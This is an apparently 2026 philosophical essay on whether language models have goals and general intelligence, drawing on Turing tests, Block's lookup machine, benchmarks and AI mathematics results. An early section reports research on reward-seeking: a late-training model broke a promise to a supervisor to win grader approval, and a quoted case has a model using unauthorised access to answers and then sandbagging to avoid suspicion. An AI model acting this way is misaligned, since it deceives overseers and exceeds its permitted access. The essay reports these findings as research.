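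Agents in 2026 often finish software tasks too long for anyone to specify every step beforehand, so they have to choose many subgoals. In *TasteVal*, the models that built their own tests of progress also chose subgoals. These findings are evidence about whether models can act towards a goal and choose subgoals, but not about whether they have intrinsic goals, because people set the tasks.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agentic systems can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. But these goals may be the system's own only in a limited sense. An agent that abandons one repair and tries another has revised a goal it chose, but it is still working on the user's request.

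It is also unclear whether models have goals at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They found the models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of goals. A model could also produce goal-like behaviour from a large set of habits, each rewarded in training.

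*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI that helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, to find out whether the model was pursuing the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that seeks what its developers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right things.

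The researchers therefore made two copies of the same version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
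|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The task was the same and only the information about the grader had changed, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not produce this difference. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on choices such as whether to use double quotation marks. The researchers found little or no comparable increase when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

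The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the results describe versions of o3 without safety training. They are still good evidence of acting towards a goal, since the late version's conduct depended on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. The model also broke the promise as a means to that goal. Højmark and colleagues cite a more elaborate case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then chose for itself the subgoal of avoiding suspicion. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

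Neither case shows an intrinsic goal in Jaeger's sense. Developers built the grader and trained the model to score well, so the reward-seeking came from outside. But the results make it harder to say, as Jaeger does, that a program "always acts on behalf of an agent". According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the supervisor had been promised it. The grader is a program and has no interests to serve. Training can evidently produce a goal that the trainers neither had nor wanted, much as natural selection favours reproduction but produced people who want sugar even when it harms them.

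Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seekers that treat the grader's approval as an end in itself from those that seek approval to protect some further objective, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. Their method cannot show which kind a model is, because both kinds would do whatever they expected the grader to reward.

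## Inferring minds from behaviour

Two systems can behave identically for different reasons, as Højmark and colleagues' two kinds of reward-seeker would. The same difficulty arises between people, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts, yet everyone relies on what other people say and do to conclude that they think. Defenders of language models argue that it is unfair to demand more of a machine. Most critics accept behaviour as good evidence of intelligence in a person, but deny that it is equally good evidence in a system that learned to talk from people's writing.

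### Descartes and Turing

René Descartes proposed a behavioural test for minds in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined a machine that looked exactly like a person, and thought two failings would reliably expose it. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could never respond appropriately to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things better than any human being, but it would fail at others.

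Descartes based both predictions on the claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation. He said that a machine with enough arrangements for every situation was impossible for practical purposes, but he did not say it was inconceivable.

Descartes wanted to show that machines lack reason. But if only reason makes flexible conversation possible, as he assumed, then a machine that converses flexibly must have reason. Anyone who denies that chatbots are intelligent has to reject that premise and explain how a machine can converse without reason.

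Alan Turing proposed testing machines through conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He wrote that people usually avoid this problem by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

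Turing then imagined an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. Universities use oral examinations like this to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

The polite convention and the oral examination support the defenders in different ways. The convention is an appeal to consistency, which leaves open whether it is correct. The examination provides evidence, because a candidate who has only memorised a speech won't be able to answer questions the speech doesn't cover.

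### Passing the Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes, they had to decide which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

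| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

In a Turing test run by Jones and Bergen, judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human and which was a machine. When GPT-4.5 was given the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges chose it over the actual human more often than they would have by guessing at random. Without the persona, the language models were given only the goal of convincing the judge that they were human and useful background such as recent news. The test also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and fills in stock replies. In a later study, Jones and Bergen extended the conversations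 to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5, which also won at least half its games.

This result counts against Descartes's prediction about language, at least for short conversations, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with a persona as without one, though the model was the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can do arithmetic and write programs and ELIZA can't, so the test does not measure what most people mean by intelligence.

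The judges' behaviour helps explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something any AI should know. To win, a model therefore had to hide some of its abilities. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He added that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

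### Evidence in tiers

The defenders' fullest case does not depend on imitation. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use the Turing test as only the lowest of three tiers of evidence. (One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the test.) Johnson describes the tiers as follows:

1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
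2. Expert level: gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

Their reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A doctor reasons this way in diagnosing measles from a fever and a particular rash. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues observe that people do not "peer inside" each other's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and although no single test is decisive, "evidence accumulates". The argument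 runs roughly as follows:

1. People talk sensibly and solve problems across many subjects, and the best explanation is that they are generally intelligent.
2. Language models now do the same, often at the level of an expert.
3. It would be biased to demand stronger evidence from a machine than from a person.
4. So the best explanation of the models' behaviour is that they are generally intelligent too.

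Much of the argument's force comes from the range of tasks a language model can do. A special-purpose trick can explain how a calculator does arithmetic or how a chess program wins, but when the same model writes poems, repairs software and solves physics problems, a separate trick for each subject is a less attractive explanation.

Chen and colleagues also try to remove requirements that people do not meet. They argue that intelligence need not be perfect, cover every subject, work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. Models confidently assert falsehoods, but so do people with false memories. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

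The chess comparison works only if intelligence means what a system can do now. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, would consider the faster learner more intelligent. Most of the other objections concern the third step. The critics deny that they are biased, because they think they have good reasons to interpret the same behaviour differently in a machine.

### A machine with every reply on file

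The best-known objection to inferring intelligence from conversation comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. For the machine's side, they might choose whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

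Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies its programmers stored in advance. It would pass any Turing test of an hour or less, whatever the judge asked. Yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of and put in. Two systems could therefore behave identically even if only one were intelligent, so intelligence cannot simply be a matter of behaving sensibly.

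A rough calculation shows how large such a table would have to be. If a conversation contains 500 words and each could be any of 20,000, the number of possible sequences is

20,000^500 = 2^500 × 10^2000 ≈ 10^2150

Most possible word sequences are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves an enormous number. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^500 possible 500-word conversations, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block considered an estimate of 10^1500, based on 100 sentences of 20 words each.

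No real chatbot can store a reply to every possible conversation, because there are too many. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers in which to store everything it has learned, so it has to construct most of its replies. Descartes made a similar practical argument that no machine could have room for a separate response to every situation.

The size of Block's lookup table does not show that a system small enough to exist must be intelligent. ELIZA, for example, is tiny and works by tricks. Block suggested that a modest table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might converse as well as most people do, particularly since people get bored and stop listening. How much such tricks can achieve is an empirical question, but they would have to achieve much more to produce expert work in many fields than to sustain an hour of conversation.

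The machine's size does not rescue the definition that Block was attacking. His opponents held that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single conceivable exception refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not, as he thought, in its internal processes. But Chen and colleagues do not need the definition. They need only the claim that intelligence is the most likely explanation of what models do, which a remote possibility doesn't undermine. Similarly, footprints on a beach are good evidence that somebody walked there, although a sculptor could have carved them.

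Block's argument does not rule out intelligent machines. He denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he wrote, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own although they owe much of it to their parents. He also thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

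Block argued that the machine only echoes someone else's intelligence. He compared it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so his play is no evidence that he is good at chess. A critic of language models can make the same complaint about a chatbot's essay on a familiar subject. The complaint is harder to make about a solution that nobody had found before, because the model had no one to copy it from.

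John Searle made a more sweeping claim in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think he understands the language, but he does not. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding. Because this conclusion applies to every possible program, new evidence about what models can do does not affect it. One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Like the octopus story, however, Searle's argument is about understanding rather than intelligence.

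### How the behaviour came about

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but denies that treating machines differently is biased. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should consider all the evidence, including how the behaviour came about. When a person answers a hard question, the listener knows that the answer came from a human brain, and would think less of the answer if the person had looked it up on a phone.

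Maudlin compares inferring a mind from behaviour to recognising real fruit in a grocery store. A customer can tell at a glance that the apples grew on a tree. But if the customer learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, people know that large teams of engineers built language models to produce human-like text.

He is right that a demand for equal treatment cannot justify ignoring what is known about a system's training. But this information can also strengthen the case for intelligence, for example by showing that a model could not have seen the answer. Better tests help too, just as cutting open a wax apple exposes a fake that passes at a glance.

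Maudlin goes further than this principle requires. When another reader asked whether any performance could show that a system unlike a human was intelligent, Maudlin answered that output alone never could, because of Block's machine. Block's machine would be impossibly large, but Maudlin replied that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

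He also thinks that intelligence requires producing behaviour in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, and that a talking alien would be better evidence of it than a talking computer, since the alien would presumably have evolved. Block's standard is more permissive, because it excludes only certain kinds of process. The alien example also seems persuasive largely because we assume the alien didn't learn to talk by copying us. If it had spent years imitating human radio broadcasts, its small talk would be less impressive, even though it had evolved. Its origins would matter less if it explained a new theorem without ever having encountered human talk.

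Salvaggio makes a related complaint. The industry builds systems to show the outward signs of thought, so he considers it circular to judge them by those same signs. The concern is justified, because training can improve a sign without improving what it is supposed to indicate, just as a salesman can practise looking sincere without becoming more honest. But some signs are harder to separate from what they indicate. Engineers build aircraft to fly and then test whether they fly, which is not circular. Salvaggio accepts something similar about programming. Because code either works or fails, he finds it hard to tell a system that only seems able to program from one that can.

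In the discussion below Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal scholar Brian Leiter gave an example of what imitation might miss. Judges' written opinions give legal reasons for their decisions, but Leiter argues that some decisions depend on the judges' views about policy or politics, which the opinions leave out. He reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, which fits the hypothesis that models only imitate what they have read. Another reader suggested that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A very clever person who had learned law only from published opinions might well make the same mistake, so the example does little to settle which explanation is correct.

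### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equal black boxes. He argues that we do not fully understand the mechanism behind people's intelligent behaviour and have no rival to intelligence as an explanation for it. Engineers designed the model, however, to optimise its predictions of tokens, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence, researchers would therefore need evidence that the known mechanism alone could not fully account for what the system does.

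The difference he describes is real, and it matters for fluent conversation because a system trained to continue human text will produce text that resembles conversation, whatever else it can do. But treating "it predicts tokens" as a complete explanation of how a model solves a difficult problem comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

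Explaining a system's behaviour by its mechanism need not rule out explaining it by intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, compares saying that a language model "predicts the next word" to saying that he is "firing neurons" as he writes an essay. He is firing neurons, but he is also writing an essay. If a full physical explanation ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would show that people aren't intelligent either.

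Vannacci can answer that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so people would remain intelligent however well scientists understood their brains. That is reasonable, but it means that a known mechanism does not by itself count against intelligence. His condition is also too strong. No computer could meet it, because everything a computer does results from its mechanism, yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is not impossible in principle.

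### Approximation and new mathematics

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, is the longer version of another reply to Chen and colleagues. They call it a conceptual error to confuse "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation" with intelligence. Developers can train models for particular tests, so high scores may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The Turing test can also be manipulated. They give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose creators presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its mistakes.

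Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue mainly that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do this with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi et al. point out that this does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly outside that task. They conclude that similarity of behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

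The warning about the pigeons is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Scientists can test whether the pigeons' skill extends to other tasks by giving them those tasks and observing more behaviour. Behaviour can also show error correction, for instance when an agent notices that a test has failed and repairs its own change. A narrow range of behaviour is poor evidence of a general ability, and testing a wider range of unfamiliar tasks gives better evidence.

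By early 2026, models had solved a few of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that these were isolated results, that some of the problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than deep, and that the models had mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. This was a fair assessment at the time. A mathematical paper quoted at Leiter Reports called such problems "low-hanging fruit" and noted that several apparently new solutions were already in the literature. One reader there went further and saw no reason to expect that models would ever produce original proofs.

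Later results made much of this out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model worked on most of its problems from a single prompt. In November, Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). These results span many problems, including a famous one. Copying is an implausible explanation for the Riemann proof because mathematicians had searched for one for more than 150 years.

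The claim about recombination is harder to assess because human mathematicians also combine known methods. Readers at Leiter Reports made a similar point by contrasting interpolation (filling in between known examples) with extrapolation (going beyond them). One reader replied that the contrast is hard to apply to language models, because they represent text in spaces with so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the known examples.

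The critics also observed that models depend on human guidance, and Alpöge did guide Claude's approach until late in the work. But this guidance does not make it more likely that Claude imitated an existing proof.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows more exactly where the two sides disagree. Suppose that the hypothesis is "this system has a general ability to reason". The rule says:

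new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The two probabilities on the right are called likelihoods, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and a high ratio means it strongly supports the hypothesis. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration.

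| Evidence | Probability if the system can reason | Probability if it cannot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person talks fluently for an hour | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| A model trained on human talk does so | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 1.2 |
| A person solves a hard, new problem | 0.20 | 0.001 | 200 |
| A model does so | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a person can reason, and the same for a model. An hour of fluent talk raises the probability to about 91% for the person but only to about 12% for the model. Few people who cannot reason could talk like that for an hour, but a model that cannot reason might well do so, because its developers trained it on human talk. The critics are therefore right that the same behaviour can be strong evidence of reasoning in a person and weak evidence in a model, and an observer who treats the two differently need not be biased.

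If the model then solves the new problem, the probability rises from 12% to about 73%. This assumes that, among systems that can reason and among those that can't, fluency does not affect the chance of solving the problem. Skill at imitating talk helps much less with solving a problem whose solution nobody has written down than with talking fluently. A sceptic might think that a model without any general ability would solve such a problem 10% of the time, perhaps by trying many combinations of known methods. If a model with general ability were only twice as likely to solve it, the probability would rise to about 21%.

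The main disagreement is about the second likelihood, the probability that a model would behave this way without being intelligent. Maudlin and Salvaggio think it is high for fluent talk. Chen and colleagues could agree and keep their argument, since their evidence also includes expert work in many fields, and they think the likelihood is low for the evidence as a whole. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think it is much higher, because developers may have trained the models on similar tests and because recombining known techniques may be enough to produce the behaviour. Vannacci in effect sets it at 1 for everything a model does, since he thinks the mechanism already explains all of it. No behaviour could then count as evidence of intelligence. Block's machine shows only that the likelihood is never exactly zero.

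When a model fails, the strength of the evidence against its intelligence depends partly on how likely an intelligent system would be to fail in the same way. According to a reader at Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked models early in 2026 to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. The possums looked good, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. Someone who thinks an intelligent system would be very unlikely to make this mistake will treat it as strong evidence against intelligence. Another reader thought developers had added the image component to the language model later without integrating the two properly. If so, an intelligent model might easily make the mistake, and the failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues reason similarly when they compare models' false statements to human errors.

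These calculations also show how factual objections differ from a true charge of category error. A critic who thinks that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent starts with a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero. That critic denies that there is anything for the evidence to support, rather than weighing it differently from Chen and colleagues. Maudlin, like Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that the evidence is weak, which would be unnecessary if the hypothesis made no sense.

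### Whether usage will settle the matter

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

Rapaport treats this as two predictions. He thinks the use of words has changed, since the public talks to language models, asks their advice and treats them as intelligent. Educated opinion has not changed in the same way, because many experts still think the models lack important parts of intelligence. He therefore distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and accept what they find, from incredulous ones, who probe for weaknesses. In his view, models had passed the test with credulous judges by January 2026, but not the test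 with incredulous ones.

Rapaport lists 18 features that an incredulous judge might look for, including making plans, revising beliefs, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth. The list is meant as research goals, not a proof that machines cannot be intelligent, and he warns that models may already have some of the features he says they lack. Some of his doubts look dated. For example, he saw no evidence that models could make their own plans, but agents now plan and carry out work that takes hours.

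Rapaport compares the Turing test to a television cooking competition, in which the verdict depends partly on the judges' tastes. He concludes that the test was always about how people would react to an apparently intelligent machine, and that whether people consider a machine intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. This is a plausible account of how people will come to use the word "intelligent". The use of "computer" changed similarly. In 1936 Turing used it only for people who did calculations, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones, and hardly anyone now disputes that a laptop computes.

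But usage can change without anyone learning more about the machines. People call their phones smart without believing they think. Even if everyone began to call language models intelligent, Maudlin and Chen could still disagree about how likely a system with no general ability would be to prove a new theorem. People would also still need to know when to rely on a model's answers. Rapaport once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. It had combined two men with the same name, and Rapaport found the mistake only because he checked.

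## Benchmarks, and evidence other than behaviour

Rapaport caught the false claim about David Alan Grier by checking one answer. Researchers check thousands at a time with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score many models. Evidence from behaviour is very plausibly indispensable, since it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a system was intelligent without finding out what it does. It doesn't follow that behaviour is the only evidence, though defenders of the models often treat it that way because nobody can observe a mind directly. Researchers can also inspect and alter a language model's parts, which they can rarely do with a person, and developers can look up what it was trained on.

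### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test can give consistent results and still lack it. A mathematician who reads no German will get the same low score every time on an arithmetic test written in German, because it mostly tests her German.

Validity also depends on who or what takes the test. A driving test covers only a few of the situations a driver will meet. It works because people who can manage a roundabout and a hill start can usually handle the others too. An examiner could not assume this about a machine that engineers had built to complete the test route.

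Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). One of his examples concerned image-labelling programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Such a program might call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus because it could not answer "stripes", though the mistake seemed to show that it did not see as people do. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed such patterns to people, the people guessed the program's label more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them.

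Benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. A model may answer correctly without having the ability being tested, because it had already seen the answers or because it relied on what Millière and Buckner call shallow regularities, superficial patterns that happen to go with correct answers. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024) that people also often make the opposite mistake with language models, assuming that a wrong answer shows a missing ability. For example, a model may choose wrongly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, although it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Answering the question requires the ability to comment on grammar as well as knowledge of it. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a second bias, dismissing a model's success merely because it used a different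 method from a person's.

### A benchmark that went wrong in both directions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the project's code, and tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, recommended that developers stop using it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

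The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were hard or broken. Its researchers audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Even a flawless programmer could have failed those tasks, so the scores didn't show that the best models were unable to handle a fifth of the benchmark.

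OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. That training pushes scores up, while the broken tests push them down, so 80.9% could have been too high or too low. The benchmark's retirement means only that people had less reason than they thought for either optimism or doubt about the models' programming.

### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models do things that people find easy, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest task a model can do. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four similar versions. A family was included only if at least one earlier model got its original question wrong and at least three out of four people got it right.

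Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 of 16 attempts, four at each version of a question. By that measure, the same five models averaged about 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a system with a 99% chance of success on each attempt would succeed 16 times in a row only 85% of the time. The pattern of failures is better evidence about competence. If a model couldn't count objects at all, it should fail all four versions of a counting question. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered a given version correctly four times out of four in 93.8% of cases. If its failures on different versions were independent, it would pass all four versions to that standard 77.4% of the time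 (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%, so failing one version was only a weak predictor of failing another. That looks more like lapses in performance than a missing ability.

In one exception, a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got 78 of their 108 attempts at it wrong, but only 11 attempts at the other three versions combined. Something about that version is hard for models in general. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar question instead of the one it was asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Critics who think that models recall answers when they seem to reason would predict this mistake, though it accounts for a small share of the errors.

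A much larger share, 73%, came from misreading pictures, according to the AI model that sorted the errors. When the researchers let Gemini 4 Carbon reason less, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision dropped only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Extra reasoning therefore did little to help it read pictures. A system that misreads a picture may still reason well, so these errors are weak evidence about reasoning.

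People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the benchmark, but each person tried a question only once, so nobody knows how they would do on 16 attempts, though they probably wouldn't be perfectly consistent. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali is facing it and turns right. When they later retried the questions they had got wrong, their second answers agreed only moderately with their first. In the trials for *Humanity's First Exam*, three out of four people named a real treaty when the question concerned an event that never happened, a mistake that someone would call proof of no understanding if a chatbot made it.

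### The ARC puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC, the visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual competition was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%.

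ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The organisers write in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tests exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out what to aim for, and planning. People can solve all of the games. The models' scores depend heavily on the software around them:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |
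|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. ARC Prize uses this set-up to treat all companies' models alike, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in it, 81.2%. But a low score there may reflect poor notes more than poor reasoning. The right-hand column is therefore more useful for judging whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, though someone who thinks a good memory is part of intelligence has a reason to prefer the standard score.

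GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That is impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but the action count includes only what the model did inside the game, not the trillions of words it had already learned from.

Other results show how much engineers can contribute to a high score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and credits many separate design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call that model generally intelligent, so about a third of the marks evidently don't require general intelligence.

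But Frieder's agents did not train on the test games. Each agent used a short burst of actions to test a guess about the rules, then recorded which guesses it had confirmed and which it had ruled out. Gopnik described four-year-olds doing much the same with blocks and a blicket detector, and said that models could not do this. The games are small and purely digital, as a critic can point out, but that is a difference in scope between what the agents did and what the children did.

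### Solved problems as a proxy

Mathematicians also disagree about what success shows. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It accepts that language models can now solve major open problems, but objects that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If solutions arrive faster than anyone can do this, models may solve more problems without improving conceptual understanding.

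The medallists do not take a position on whether the model that found a proof understands it, so quoting them does not support the category error objection. The understanding they want to protect belongs to the mathematical community, and they even write of "AI-conceived ideas" that need willing mathematicians to develop them.

Their point about proxies is still relevant to the models. A proof is valid whoever finds it, but whether it is evidence of insight depends on how it was found. People cannot try millions of combinations of known methods, so a person who proves a hard theorem almost certainly had some insight into it. More evidence is needed to conclude the same of a machine that can try that many.

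*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts, contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, of LMU in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that understanding is always selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. A standard strict enough to exclude language models on this ground might also exclude many mathematicians. Doğan points out that universities have themselves long rewarded a proxy for understanding by counting papers and citations, and questions whether AI would become very good at proving theorems without gaining anything else.

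### Inside the model

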